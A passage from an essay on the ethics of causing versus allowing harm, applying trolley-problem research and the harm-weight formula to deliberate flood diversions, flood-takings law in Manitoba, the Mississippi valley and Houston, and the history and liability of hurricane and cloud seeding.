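Baron and Goodwin then examined the answers that seem to go against both norm and consequences. In the original data, about 30 per cent of answers were of this kind when norm and consequences favoured the same option. They gave 100 people some of the same dilemmas and some new ones, and asked them which option had the better outcome and which the moral rules favoured. By the original researchers' classification, 26 per cent of answers went against both in one version of the virus dilemma and 40 per cent in another. By the respondents' own classification, the figures were 7 and 9 per cent. Many people had not accepted the story as written. One respondent, for example, proposed to fly in specialists from the student's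 home country. People who answered quickly also gave more of these answers, so carelessness probably played a part.

Gawronski and Ng report that the model has fitted the data adequately in most studies, and that people's scores for consequences and norms were quite stable over a month, with test-retest correlations of 0.81 and 0.84. The correlation for inaction, the score that Baron and Goodwin doubt, was only 0.41. Together with the vaccine and missile experiments, this suggests that most of the resistance to harmful intervention comes from an objection to causing harm, and less from a general reluctance to act. People who object to causing harm may well accept an intervention that harms nobody, which people who dislike acting would still resist.

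### Trolley judgments across countries and a choice about mice

The pattern of judgments Thomson described also appears among non-philosophers and speakers of languages other than English. Gawronski and Ng describe a study by Bago and colleagues in 45 countries. In every country, people were more willing to pull the switch than to push the man off the footbridge. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, also included the loop. Overall, 81 per cent approved of sacrificing one person to save five in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop and 51 per cent on the footbridge. The loop therefore lowers approval less than the footbridge does, although the one person's death is a means of saving the five in both cases.

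One reason may be that people object to physical force as well as to using someone as a means. In experiments reviewed by Gawronski and Ng, people found a killing least acceptable when the agent both intended the harm and used personal force on the victim. An engineer at a control panel does neither, so surveys about the footbridge case may overstate opposition to a flood diversion.

People do not always act as they say they would. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that a painful but non-lethal electric shock was about to hit a cage of five mice, and that they could press a button to send it to a cage with one mouse instead. The shock was not real, but participants did not know that when they chose. Eighty-four per cent pressed the button, compared with 66 per cent of a separate group who only imagined the situation. Participants' answers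 to the usual trolley questions did not predict who would press. The study weakens the case for inferring behaviour from questionnaires, and suggests that questionnaires may exaggerate people's reluctance to act. It is less clear whether this applies to human victims, since Caviola and colleagues have found that people more readily accept harming some animals to save others than harming some humans to save others.

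Trolley cases also state the results of each choice as certain. Gawronski and Ng describe four experiments in Britain that replaced statements that something "will" happen with statements that it "might". Participants then gave less weight to the balance of harms and benefits, but showed no reliable change in their regard for norms or their preference for inaction. An uncertain forecast may therefore weaken support for an intervention because people give its benefits less weight, without making them more averse to acting.

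### Harm from nature and harm from people

An environmental intervention usually replaces a harm from nature with a harm from people. If people judge natural harms less harshly, they may prefer a natural flood to a managed one for reasons unrelated to the distinction between acts and omissions.

There is evidence that people judge harms more lightly when nature causes them. Kahneman and Ritov (1994) found in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* that people were more willing to support measures against environmental problems when humans had caused them. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) report four experiments in *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* in which people judged the same outcome, such as a given number of birds killed by oil, more negatively when humans caused it than when nature did. The feelings that each hazard aroused accounted statistically for the difference.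 A human cause can justify anger, and perhaps making the polluter pay, but dying in an oil spill is no worse for the birds than dying in a natural seep.

Some people object to altering nature before they consider who would be harmed. In *The Aversion to Tampering with Nature (ATN) Scale*, Raimi, Wolske and colleagues (2020) developed a short questionnaire to measure this discomfort. People with high scores were more opposed to geoengineering, genetically modified organisms and pesticides, among other things, and scores also predicted donations to a cause that opposed tampering. The scores were related to disgust and to an aversion to "playing God", a phrase that some of Spranca and colleagues' students had used about Sam and his train. Since the train case doesn't involve altering nature, the phrase can express an objection either to tampering with nature or to choosing who will be hurt.

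Experiments could separate these reactions by varying the source of a threat independently of the response to it. Suppose a flood threatens a city, either because of heavy rain or because a company neglected its dam, and an engineer can divert the water onto a few farms. If people are equally reluctant to approve the diversion in both cases, their reluctance must be about what the engineer would do, not the source of the threat. If they are more willing to approve it when the company is to blame, they are treating the natural flood more leniently. People who are averse to tampering would oppose diverting a natural river even onto empty land. The vaccine and missile experiments did not make these comparisons, and the surveys about oil and birds did not ask anyone to choose between acting and holding back. When people oppose an actual intervention, any of the three reactions could be responsible.

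## Flooding some homes to save more

Governments have sometimes deliberately flooded one place to protect another. In May 2011, the Assiniboine River in Manitoba was carrying an unprecedented amount of water, and its dikes seemed likely to fail somewhere between Portage la Prairie and Winnipeg. A breach would flood 850 properties across about 500 square kilometres. The provincial government could relieve the pressure by cutting the dike at Hoop and Holler Bend, just east of Portage la Prairie, but this might flood 150 other homes across about 180 square kilometres. It cut the dike on 14 May. In an article for Western News, the philosopher Anthony Skelton compared the decision to turning the trolley away from five people and toward one.

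### The cut at Hoop and Holler Bend

If each property counts as one unit of harm, the cut would prevent 850 units and cause 150, a ratio of about 5.7. Anyone whose harm weight, w, is below that ratio would approve the cut. A consequentialist, with a w of 1, would approve it easily. Someone with a w of 5, roughly the lowest value that rules out the transplant, would only just approve it.

The cut also looks like redirection, since the river was already threatening homes and the government changed which ones it would reach. If so, w should be only a little above 1, and the margin is wide. The cut does not seem worse than turning the trolley, even though the dike had been protecting the 150 homes and removing a barrier can count as doing harm. The switch's setting also protects the workman on the side track until the bystander changes it.

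The figure of 5.7 depends on what one counts and how much one trusts the forecast. Measured by area, the ratio is only about 2.8. It also falls to 2.8 if the dikes had an even chance of holding while the cut was certain to flood all 150 homes. At that ratio, someone with a w of 3 would have had to leave the dike alone. The damage turned out to be much less than officials had predicted, but they had to decide based on the forecast, and it would be unfair to judge them by anything else.

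One of the objections Skelton considered is that the government used the 150 households as a mere means. He replied that flooding their homes was a by-product, because the homes did not help stop the larger flood, as they would have if someone had pushed them into the river to block it. This seems right about the homes but less clearly right about the land. The plan needed fields to hold the water, even if it did not need anyone to live there. Using a person's field is much less serious than using his body, but it still uses something that belongs to him.

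Another objection is that the government harmed people intentionally. Skelton replies that this gives no special reason to leave the dike alone. If people intend everything they foresee, then leaving the dike alone would have meant intending to flood 850 properties. If intention means something narrower, the government intended the cut and only foresaw the damage. However, this reply answers only an objection based on double effect. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing can grant all of it and still say that cutting the dike flooded the 150, while leaving it alone would only have failed to save the 850.

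Skelton's last objection concerns fairness. The decision was not arbitrary, but it gave the 150 households no chance of escaping, whereas a coin toss would have given both groups an equal chance. He rejected the coin toss because it gives no weight to the additional households downstream. A lottery weighted by the number of households in each group would partly meet this complaint, since the larger group would have a larger chance of escaping. The table compares the options, assuming the forecasts were certain.

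| Decision | Chance that the 150 are spared | Chance that the 850 are spared | Expected number of properties flooded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the dike | 0% | 100% | 150 |
| Hold a weighted lottery | 15% | 85% | 255 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 500 |
| Leave the dike alone | 100% | 0% | 850 |

Even the weighted lottery floods 105 more properties on average than the cut. That is a lot of extra flooding to accept in order to give people a 15 per cent chance, particularly when the government could do something else for them, such as paying for their losses.

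Skelton did not think officials should decide by numbers alone. He wanted them to reason openly, rely on impartial experts and show a substantial net benefit, because bias can easily corrupt this kind of judgment. He also questioned Manitoba premier Greg Selinger's reassurance that this was a one-in-300-year flood. If climate change makes such floods more common, the same households may have to make the sacrifice repeatedly, and it becomes harder to treat each decision as an isolated emergency.

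### Floodways on the Mississippi

On the day Manitoba cut its dike, the US Army Corps of Engineers opened the Morganza spillway in Louisiana. The Mississippi was having its worst flood since 1927. Major General Michael Walsh, who commanded the Corps' operations in the valley, had to decide when to flood farmland to save the cities downstream, but a flood plan already specified where the water should go and at what river levels.

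Walsh describes the sequence in *Getting Personal*. The plan called for opening the Birds Point–New Madrid Floodway, in Missouri, when the river reached 61 feet at Cairo, Illinois. On the night of 1 May, the forecast rose to 63 feet. Missouri's attorney general had asked the Supreme Court to stop the operation, which would submerge 130,000 acres, but the Court refused. The Corps blew up the levee the next day, diverting about a fifth of the river's flow. A week later it opened a second floodway near New Orleans, and then it opened Morganza to protect Baton Rouge.

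Before opening Morganza, the Corps held meetings with the farmers and townspeople in the water's path. At one of them, a colonel put his hand four feet up a pole to show how high the water would come. People had time to hire trailers and move their belongings to higher ground. Walsh reports that nobody died and that no land flooded outside the projected area. He also says that the levees downstream would have failed if the floodways had stayed closed. He was defending his own decision, but the plan, drawn up long before, was based on the same view of the danger.

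In *The Economics of Flooding*, Kousky and Zeckhauser (2011) presented these diversions as a trolley problem. They judged that flooding the river cities would have caused losses "orders of magnitude greater" than flooding the farms and small towns. If that means at least a hundred times greater, the diversions pass for any w below 100, ignoring the chance that the levees might have held. Kousky and Zeckhauser still thought there was a better way to handle emergencies in which the government takes private property to reduce expected losses. The people whose farms and homes were flooded protested that responsible governments do not impose massive costs on their citizens.

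The flood of 1927 shows how officials can treat people badly even when a diversion harms fewer people than it is meant to protect. To protect New Orleans, officials dynamited the levee at Caernarvon, below the city. The water drove thousands of people out of St Bernard and Plaquemines parishes, which no plan had designated as a floodway. The city's leaders had promised to pay for the damage, but most of the victims received little or nothing. Levees upstream gave way soon afterwards, so New Orleans would probably have escaped flooding without the breach.

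A family given a week's warning to move out loses a house and perhaps a year's crop, whereas the workman on the side track loses his life. In the formula, warning reduces H, the harm done, and leaves w unchanged.

Designating a floodway in advance changes what people can reasonably expect. Thomson's mayor had promised the convalescents that their disused track was safe, which is why turning the trolley onto them seems wrong. By contrast, the authorities have told the owner of a farm in a well-known floodway that the water may come, so he can pay less for the land and avoid building on it. A fixed trigger for opening the floodway also makes it harder for a powerful city to choose its victims at the last moment, as New Orleans did in 1927. But designation does not amount to consent. Planners may choose a district because its people are poor or have little influence, and people who don't know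 about the designation can't plan for it.

### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *The Trolley Problem of Climate Change*, Patashnik explains how courts have applied this to floods. In *Pumpelly v. Green Bay Co.* (1871), the Supreme Court found a taking where a dam authorised by Wisconsin had put a man's land under water. In 1917 it extended the rule to land that a dam flooded repeatedly but not constantly. *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012) established that even temporary flooding can be a taking. In such cases, courts consider how long the flooding lasts, how severe it is, whether the government intended or could foresee it, and what the owner could reasonably expect.

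Owners have a strong reason to argue that a flood was a taking. In 1928, Congress gave the federal government broad immunity from ordinary claims for flood damage, but Congress cannot remove the government's constitutional duty to pay for property it takes.

That duty does not cover failures to protect people. When levees failed around New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, owners blamed the government both for the levees and for a navigation channel that had increased the storm surge. In *St. Bernard Parish Government v. United States* (2018), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that the government can be liable for a taking only when it acts. Owners must also show that they would have been better off without the government's actions, including those that reduced the risk. Anyone who claims damages for altered weather has the same difficulty proving what would otherwise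 have happened.

American law therefore treats doing and allowing harm very differently, but this doesn't amount to setting w above 1, because a taking need not be wrongful and courts usually let the government proceed as long as it pays. Under US law, Manitoba might have faced claims from 150 owners for cutting the dike, but it would have faced none from the other 850 for letting the dikes fail, unless it had done something else to cause their losses.

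This difference can reasonably be defended. The Supreme Court has said that the Fifth Amendment's compensation requirement exists to stop the government from making a few people bear burdens that the public as a whole should bear. A household below the cut loses its home so that others can keep theirs. A household flooded without a cut may lose just as much and need just as much help, but nobody sacrificed its property to save someone else's. The argument justifies paying the first household even if the cut was clearly right.

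Under an old exception to the rule, the doctrine of public necessity, the government may destroy property in an emergency without paying for it. A Pennsylvania court in 1788 recalled the folly of the Lord Mayor of London, who would not pull down houses to stop the Great Fire of 1666 because he feared being sued for trespass. In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), the Supreme Court accepted that the city owed nothing for a building it had destroyed to stop a fire. The Court reached the same result in 1952 for oil facilities in Manila that the army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese.

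The legal scholar Brian Lee, whose work Patashnik discusses, points out that courts in these cases have treated two questions as one. An emergency can make it necessary to destroy a building without making it necessary to leave the owner unpaid. Refusing payment may sometimes be justified because it is too hard to work out who lost what, especially if the fire would have burned the building anyway, or because the government cannot afford to pay. Neither reason depends on how urgent the danger was. In 2013, the Federal Circuit nevertheless made urgency the test in a case about timber that the Forest Service had burned to slow a wildfire, requiring the government to show an imminent danger and an actual emergency.

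### The Houston reservoirs

Hurricane Harvey tested these rules in August 2017. The Corps had built the Addicks and Barker dams west of Houston in the 1940s, after two destructive storms. Their reservoirs are usually dry, but during storms they hold back water that would otherwise run into the city. When Harvey stalled over Houston, the Corps first closed the gates, and the rising water spread upstream beyond government-owned land. It then opened the gates and flooded neighbourhoods downstream. Owners both upstream and downstream sued, each group claiming that the Corps had flooded its property to protect others.

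About 14,000 homes stood inside the reservoirs, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that many owners did not know it. The trial court in *In re Upstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs v. USA* chose 13 upstream properties as test cases and found the government liable in 2019. The government appealed and lost in December 2025.

In *Ablan v. US* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit relied heavily on the Corps' planning. The engineers had considered buying all the land that a storm of 31.4 inches would flood. They recommended buying only the lower part, having calculated that the interest saved would exceed the probable damage. They recognised that the government would eventually have to flood the rest to protect the city. Harvey dropped about 31 inches on the area over four days, almost exactly the rainfall they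 had planned for.

The judges concluded that the government had taken a permanent right to flood the land, known as a flowage easement. One flood was enough to establish this, because more would foreseeably follow. They rejected the defence of necessity because the Corps was deciding which private citizens would get the water, rather than reacting to an unforeseeable emergency. The upstream owners' case is morally very different from that of a designated floodway, because the Corps had designated their land in its plans without buying the right to use it or making sure that they knew.

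The owners won their case but have not been compensated for all their losses. The trial court awarded $454,535 plus interest for six test properties, with individual awards ranging from about $1,400 to $195,550. The appeals court upheld payment for damaged belongings but disallowed compensation for lost rent and the cost of living elsewhere during repairs. It also allowed the trial court to deduct emergency aid that owners had already received. In July 2026, the government was still seeking more time to ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

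The downstream suit took longer. The trial court dismissed it in 2020, and the appeals court revived it in 2022 (summarised in LSU Law's *Hurricane Harvey Takings Cases*). In April 2026 the trial judge, who considered 12 test properties, ruled for the owners on liability in *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs* (Smith, 2026). The court has yet to set damages. The Corps' manual required it to open the gates once the water was high enough and still rising. The Corps did so around midnight on 28 August, for the first time in the dams' history. Releases peaked at 13,800 cubic feet per second, about seven times the usual limit for the two dams together.

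Whether this harmed the downstream owners depends on the baseline. The government wanted to compare the flood with a world without the dams, and argued that the owners would then have had even more water in their homes. The owners compared it with a world in which the gates stayed closed. Their expert concluded that ten of the twelve properties would not have flooded in that case, and that the other two would have flooded for less time.

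Smith chose the second baseline, reasoning that the owners were complaining about one decision and not about the dams. Their lawyers had warned that otherwise the government could build up credit for generations of flood protection and then flood people without paying. Smith also thought that when the project began in 1938, a reasonable owner would not have expected that it might include deliberately flooding the people downstream, since its purpose was to protect them.

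This argument has some force, since a doctor who cured a patient last year may not injure her this year on the ground that she is still better off overall. But the comparison is imperfect, because the dams and the releases belong to one system, and dams that could never release water might eventually fail. The owners' reliance on the dams is probably the stronger part of the argument. Like the convalescents on Thomson's disused track, the owners had settled in a place that the authorities had committed to keeping safe.

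Under the two rulings, the Corps must pay for damage from both the water it held back and the water it released. The upstream owners complained about the construction and operation of the dams, so the natural comparison is a world without the dams, where the downstream owners would have been worse off. If the gates had stayed closed throughout, the downstream owners would have done better, but more water would have backed up upstream. There is no single baseline against which both groups were harmed. The rulings can still be fair, since each group lost property in an effort to protect a much larger population. But they show how hard it is to say which of the Corps' choices did harm and which allowed it.

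The downstream case also shows that, if urgency is the test of necessity, an agency that acts early enough to be safe has a weaker defence than one that waits until the dam is about to break. The Corps estimated that a dam failure would put 600,000 lives at risk and cause about $21 billion in damage. Its commander testified that it could not wait for failure to become imminent, because by then it would be almost impossible to prevent. Smith treated this testimony as evidence that there had been no imminent danger. The water at Addicks peaked at about 109 feet, and by the Corps' own figures the risk of failure was zero below 111.6 feet. The owners did not claim that opening the gates was unreasonable, only that the government should pay. Before either of the recent rulings, Patashnik had identified this perverse incentive to wait.

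### Would paying lead to better decisions?

Patashnik argued in 2019 that governments should have to pay when measures against rising seas or other effects of climate change protect some property by damaging other property. He expected courts would often excuse governments from paying on grounds of necessity, and thought this would be a mistake.

His first reason is efficiency. Suppose the government spends 40 units to protect a community worth 50, and in doing so causes one unit of damage to each of 20 other owners. The total cost is 60, so society loses 10 units, though the project looks like a gain of 10 if the damage to those owners is ignored. If the government had to compensate them, its own budget would include the whole cost, and it might drop the project. His second reason is fairness, since climate change burdens everyone. Patashnik adds that people with money and influence are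 likely to get protection first, so a duty to pay would help those whose land floods instead.

In the Manitoba case, the 850 owners could in principle have afforded to compensate the 150. If the losses per property were equal, full compensation would have taken about 18 per cent of what the cut saved the 850. Everyone would then have been better off than if the dikes had failed. In the trolley problem, nobody can compensate the dead workman. If the flooded owners are fully compensated, H is close to zero and the value of w hardly matters.

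Paying owners does not resolve every objection, however. Quinn held that a person's refusal must sometimes override the greater needs of others, and an owner who is paid after the flood never had the chance to refuse. That chance matters less for a field than for a body, and most legal systems accept compulsory purchase. But it matters more for a home that someone has lived in for decades than for a field, and the Houston awards show how much a legal definition of loss can leave out.

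Patashnik considers three practical objections. Governments might become reluctant to protect anyone, but he replies that they would give up only projects whose costs exceed their benefits. The payments might strain public budgets, in which case governments could raise taxes or set up a fund that offers fixed sums to owners who agree not to sue, like the one for victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Some of the money might go to rich owners of beachfront houses, but Patashnik thinks the tax system is a better tool than property law for reducing inequality.

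His reply to the first objection is the weakest, because it assumes that the government also bears the cost of doing nothing, which it does not under US law. In Manitoba's position, the government would pay for 150 homes if it cut the dike and nothing if 850 flooded. An official who looked only at the budget would leave the dike alone, even though cutting it was much better for society. Making the government pay for harm it does, but not for harm it allows, can discourage good projects as well as bad ones.

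Patashnik accepts that his reasoning also leads to liability for inaction. Another legal scholar, Christopher Serkin, has defended a version of this for cases where the government's own rules prevent owners from protecting themselves, such as a ban on seawalls that stays in force as the sea rises. But Patashnik considers general liability for inaction too great a break with existing law. He also cites research suggesting that compensation rules have little effect on what governments decide. If so, requiring compensation would discourage few good projects but would also do little to improve efficiency, and the case for it would depend mainly on fairness.

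Governments could avoid much of this difficulty by buying flowage easements before a flood. They would then owe the payment whether or not anyone opened the gates, so it would give officials no reason to keep them closed in an emergency. Owners would know in advance that their land might be flooded, and the cost would appear in the budget while there was still time to choose a different plan. The Corps considered buying the land itself, both upstream and downstream of the Houston dams. It bought only the lower part of the upstream land, to save interest, and none of the downstream land, because it judged the cost "astronomical".

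## Seeding hurricanes to weaken them

The American scientists who tried to alter hurricanes in the twentieth century could predict much less about the results than engineers opening a floodway, who know roughly which land the water will cover. The scientists used cloud seeding, dropping particles into a cloud to turn its supercooled water (water still liquid below 0°C) to ice. Vincent Schaefer of the General Electric laboratories discovered in 1946 that dry ice (solid carbon dioxide) has this effect. The company then joined the US Navy and Army in a series of trials called Project Cirrus.

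### The hurricane of October 1947

*70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment*, by the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, describes how Project Cirrus tried the method in 1947. On 13 October, its aircraft met a hurricane 415 miles east of Jacksonville, Florida. The storm had already crossed Florida and was moving out to sea, so the scientists expected no effect on anyone ashore. One plane dropped 180 pounds of crushed dry ice into the outer clouds. The next day, the crews found that the storm had turned sharply toward land and was getting stronger. It was nearly 100 miles west of where they expected it. On 15 October it struck Savannah, Georgia. NOAA reports one death and $2 million in damage, while Smithsonian Magazine puts the damage at $23 million and says a few people died.

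Residents threatened to sue. Irving Langmuir, the head of the General Electric laboratories, encouraged them by announcing that he was "99% sure" the seeding had changed the storm's course. The military denied this but refused to release the flight details or the scientific data. Francis Reichelderfer, the chief of the Weather Bureau, disagreed with Langmuir and asked three of his staff to look for an unseeded hurricane that had followed a similar track. They found one and published the case, and the threats to sue faded.

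One matching storm shows only that a hurricane can turn like this without seeding. Later measurements give a better reason to doubt Langmuir's claim, because they showed that most hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to have much effect. The seeding probably did not cause the turn. If it had, the scientists would have had a much weaker defence than the bystander at the switch, because they seeded the storm to see what would happen, not to save anyone.

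### Project Stormfury

In 1962 the Weather Bureau and the Defense Department set up Project Stormfury, which ran until 1983 and aimed to weaken hurricanes before they reached land. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, the ring of cloud around its calm centre. Stormfury's aircraft dropped silver iodide into the clouds just outside this ring. The scientists expected the supercooled water there to freeze and release heat, which would make the outer clouds grow and draw air away from the eyewall. A wider ring would then replace the old one, and the winds would slow as a spinning skater does when she extends her arms.

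Scientists seeded four hurricanes on eight days, all far from land. On four of those days, the winds fell by 10 to 30 per cent. The researchers blamed the failures on poor seeding or a poor choice of storm. After the last attempt, on Hurricane Ginger in 1971, the project's director told reporters that the seeded clouds and the storm's structure had changed, according to Resources' *Hurricane Modification*.

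Observations of unseeded hurricanes ended these hopes in the 1980s. Hurricanes lack supercooled water, and they often form a second eyewall naturally, with their winds dropping when this happens. Stormfury's scientists had credited seeding with changes that would probably have happened anyway. Langmuir had made the same mistake when he claimed responsibility for the 1947 storm disaster.

People blamed Project Stormfury even for a storm it had not seeded. Researchers cancelled a plan to seed Hurricane Betsy in 1965, but were still held responsible for the damage when it came ashore, as Legal Planet's *Reflections on Yes They Can Control the Weather* (2024) recounts. Critics also accused the project of stealing Mexico's rain. In 1974 the oceanographer William Nierenberg complained that governments had allowed experiments on only two or three hurricanes in ten years. According to the newspaper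 article *Weather Changes*, he said governments feared their citizens would blame them if a seeded storm did harm. He was wrong to be nearly certain that seeding worked, but the governments' fear was reasonable.

### The responsibility cost

In 1972, while Stormfury's results still looked promising, Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North published "The Decision to Seed Hurricanes" in the journal *Science*. They asked whether the government should seed a hurricane that was threatening the coast. They estimated how likely the winds were to strengthen or weaken in each case, estimated the property damage from each outcome, and compared the average damage with and without seeding. They added a "government responsibility cost" to the damage from a seeded storm, because the government would have to answer for a storm it had altered.

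The table shows how this works, using invented probabilities and damage figures. Howard and his colleagues estimated that damage rises with about the fourth power of wind speed, so a storm with winds 20 per cent stronger does roughly twice the damage, and the table roughly follows that rule. It leaves out the small cost of the flights.

| Change in strongest winds before landfall | Damage | Probability if left alone | Probability if seeded |
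|---|---|---|---|
| 20% stronger | $2,000 million | 25% | 15% |
| No change | $1,000 million | 50% | 45% |
| 20% weaker | $400 million | 25% | 40% |
| **Expected damage** | | **$1,100 million** | **$910 million** |

The last row is the sum of each damage figure multiplied by its probability. Seeding saves $190 million on average. Seeded storms that strengthen contribute $300 million to the expected damage from seeding (15 per cent of $2,000 million). If officials count that damage as 50 per cent worse because the storm was seeded, the responsibility cost is $150 million and the advantage of seeding falls to $40 million. If they also add 10 per cent to the damage from seeded storms that do not change, the cost rises by another $45 million and leaving the storm alone becomes the better choice.

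Seeding can therefore be the worse option even though it makes the worst outcome less likely and reduces average damage by about a sixth. The decision depends just as much on the probabilities. If seeding has no effect, as now seems likely for Stormfury's method, the two columns of probabilities are identical and even a tiny responsibility cost rules it out.

In 1972, Howard and his colleagues concluded that seeding would place a "great responsibility" on policymakers, because an unmodified hurricane is a random natural event, whereas a modified one raises questions of liability. *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?* (Klima, Morgan and colleagues, 2011) stresses this problem of responsibility in its summary of their analysis.

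The responsibility cost in the example applies to all the damage from a strengthened storm, including damage it would have done without seeding, while the harm weight, w, in the formula S > wH applies only to harm that the intervention does.

Of 100 storms like the one in the table, 15 would strengthen after seeding. If seeding never makes a storm stronger, all 15 would have strengthened anyway. H would then be zero and seeding would be justified whatever the value of w, but officials would still add $150 million to its cost for responsibility.

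Seeding might instead strengthen five storms that would otherwise have stayed the same. It could still produce the probabilities in the table by stopping 15 storms from strengthening and weakening another 15 that would not have changed. S then averages $240 million per storm and H averages $50 million, so seeding passes for anyone whose w is below 4.8. With a w of 3, its advantage is $90 million, compared with $40 million under the responsibility cost.

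Both possibilities produce the same table. Even a perfect experiment could not distinguish them, because nobody can observe the same storm both seeded and unseeded.

### What should the cost represent?

If the cost represents a moral difference between doing and allowing harm, officials should apply it only to damage that seeding adds. They would have to estimate that damage, but they should not count all of a storm's destruction against the people who tried to weaken it. The doctrine of doing and allowing may also have little force here. If seeding changes only the winds, the households that bear its risks are the same ones it protects. In the example, seeding reduces each household's chance of facing the worst storm from 25 to 15 per cent. As with the flu vaccine, Quinn's argument about rights gives little support for refusing to seed.

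If seeding changed the storm's path, saving New Orleans but sending the hurricane to Houston, it would look like a flood diversion, because some people would benefit and others would be harmed. The National Academies' *Climate Intervention* (2015) lists both reducing storms' winds and steering them away from the coast among the aims of past experiments. Many people may also think of hurricane modification as steering, since Klima (2012) found that Florida residents expected it to change a hurricane's path and not necessarily its strength.

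Weakening a storm can also deprive people of rain. Inside Climate News' *Can Hurricanes Be Tamed?* gives the example of Hurricane Isaac, which helped relieve a drought in the American Midwest and might have helped less if someone had weakened it. Whether this would harm farmers or only deny them a benefit depends on whether the baseline includes that rain. On the moral interpretation, a government could seed fairly readily when the same people gain and lose. It would need a stronger justification, and preferably the agreement of those at risk, when other people might get the storm or lose the rain.

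Legal liability calls for a different approach. When the government compensates a family for a ruined house, the loss moves from the family to taxpayers, so adding the payment to the damage counts the same loss twice, except for lawyers' fees and similar expenses. But if an agency had to pay for all damage from seeded storms and none from unseeded ones, seeding would cost it $910 million on average, and it would have the same reason to hold back as a budget-minded official at Manitoba's dike. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by compensating hurricane victims on the same terms whether or not anyone had seeded the storm.

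Courts would struggle to do better by looking for the cause of each loss. Suppose that of every 15 seeded storms that strengthen, five do so because of seeding. If victims must show that seeding more likely than not made their storm worse, they will always lose, even though it did so in a third of these cases. If the government must instead prove that seeding did not make the storm worse, it will pay for all 15. Paying every victim a third of the additional damage would bring the average bill to $50 million per seeded storm, which equals the average harm caused by seeding. However, people would have to agree on the fraction, and they could not determine it from storm records.

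Fear of liability can also discourage scientists from explaining what happened. In June 1972, a flood devastated Rapid City, South Dakota, on a day when researchers had been seeding clouds in the area. Victims claimed damages from the federal government. One of the scientists later wrote that the possibility of lawsuits had kept his colleagues from answering their critics. They even took a discussion of how the rain had formed out of their report on that day's weather. Such silence is likely to increase suspicion, as the military's secrecy did in 1947.

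Another reason for rainmakers to be careful about what they say is that claiming credit for rain can mean accepting responsibility for the damage it causes. San Diego once agreed to pay Charley Hatfield $10,000 if he could end a drought. Torrential rain then caused a flood, and *Playing God*, a student law article, explains that he could claim the fee only by accepting responsibility for the damage. He declined responsibility but still sued for the money.

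If the responsibility cost represents public anger, officials have a practical reason to include it. The outcry of 1947 held back hurricane research for more than a decade, and people who lose trust in their government may ignore its next evacuation order. But officials can try to reduce the anger by publishing the forecast before they seed, explaining that the storm may strengthen anyway, and letting independent scientists examine the data afterwards. They may also be blamed if they don't seed, as Stormfury was after Hurricane Betsy. The comparison should exclude any blame that officials would face in both cases.

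The last possibility is that the cost reflects a bias. If so, officials should leave it out of the calculation and seed whenever that reduces expected damage. Experiments on vaccines suggest that some people reject a vaccine even when it is less risky than the disease, because they would be causing any harm it did. When seeding affects only a storm's winds, such a bias seems to best explain any reluctance that remains once people understand the odds. It does not explain objections to changing a storm's path nearly as well, since people who would otherwise have been safe have good reason to object.

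A single figure for responsibility hides these differences. In the example, $150 million would be too high as a moral charge unless w was at least 4. As a measure of liability, most of it would be double counting. Public anger might justify the figure for a time, but that would be a reason to explain the programme better before the next storm, not a permanent argument against seeding.

### Why natural changes look like the seeders' work

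Klima and colleagues studied a newer idea, in which floating pumps bring cold water to the surface ahead of a hurricane to deprive it of heat. They assumed the pumps would work and asked how much they could achieve. They simulated 27 ways a storm like Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, might develop in the 48 hours before it reached Miami. Wind speed varied naturally by more than the pumps reduced it, so a storm could still grow stronger after the pumps were used, though less than it would have without them.

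Hugh Willoughby, who studied Stormfury's results, gave the example of a Category 3 hurricane that would have become a Category 5, the highest level on the scale, but reaches land as a Category 4 because scientists seeded it. The seeding reduces the damage, but the public sees a hurricane grow stronger after scientists interfered with it.

The effect of seeding should be judged against what the storm would have become without it, which nobody saw. People who blame the scientists here instead compare the storm with its state before seeding. In the trolley problem, the track shows where the trolley was going, so the bystander at the switch can point to the five people he saved. The scientists have only a forecast of what the unseeded storm would have done, and forecasts of hurricane strength are uncertain enough for a critic to choose one that supports blaming them.

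Evidence from many storms would help, but would take a long time to collect. If seeding had the effect shown in the table, a trial would need about 125 seeded hurricanes and as many unseeded ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect on average winds at the usual level of statistical significance. Stormfury seeded only four hurricanes. A government that started seeding now would face accusations about particular storms long before it could show that the programme was working.

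In the most likely of Klima and colleagues' simulated storms, fitting shutters to every home in Florida and Georgia prevented slightly more damage than cooling the sea by 1°C. They still thought that, after costs, pumps to cool the sea could save more than stronger buildings in an intense storm, if the pumps worked. But ordinary precautions such as shutters have an advantage that a table of expected damage leaves out. They protect a house whichever way the storm turns, and nobody will suspect that they changed its path.

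### The Texas floods and state bans

Scientists had seeded the storm that struck Savannah in 1947. By contrast, when floods killed more than 100 people in Texas on 4 July 2025, many people online blamed Rainmaker, a start-up that had seeded different clouds in another part of the state. KRDO reported that the company's last flight was on 2 July, when it seeded two small clouds near Runge, about 150 miles from the worst flooding in Kerr County. Seeding material usually stays in the air for only a few hours. Scientists consulted for Science Feedback's *Texas floods not caused by cloud seeding or dam release* concluded that the seeding had effectively no influence on the flooding rain, which came from exceptionally moist air over a region known for flash floods.

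The accusation spread anyway. PolitiFact traced one version to a user who posted a government document about Rainmaker's work and wrongly claimed that the work took place directly over the flooded area. Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser to President Trump, publicly asked the company for an explanation. Its chief executive, Augustus Doricko, replied and published the flight logs. The Daily Herald's *He seeded clouds over Texas. Then came the conspiracy theories* quotes him calling the week "nonstop pandemonium".

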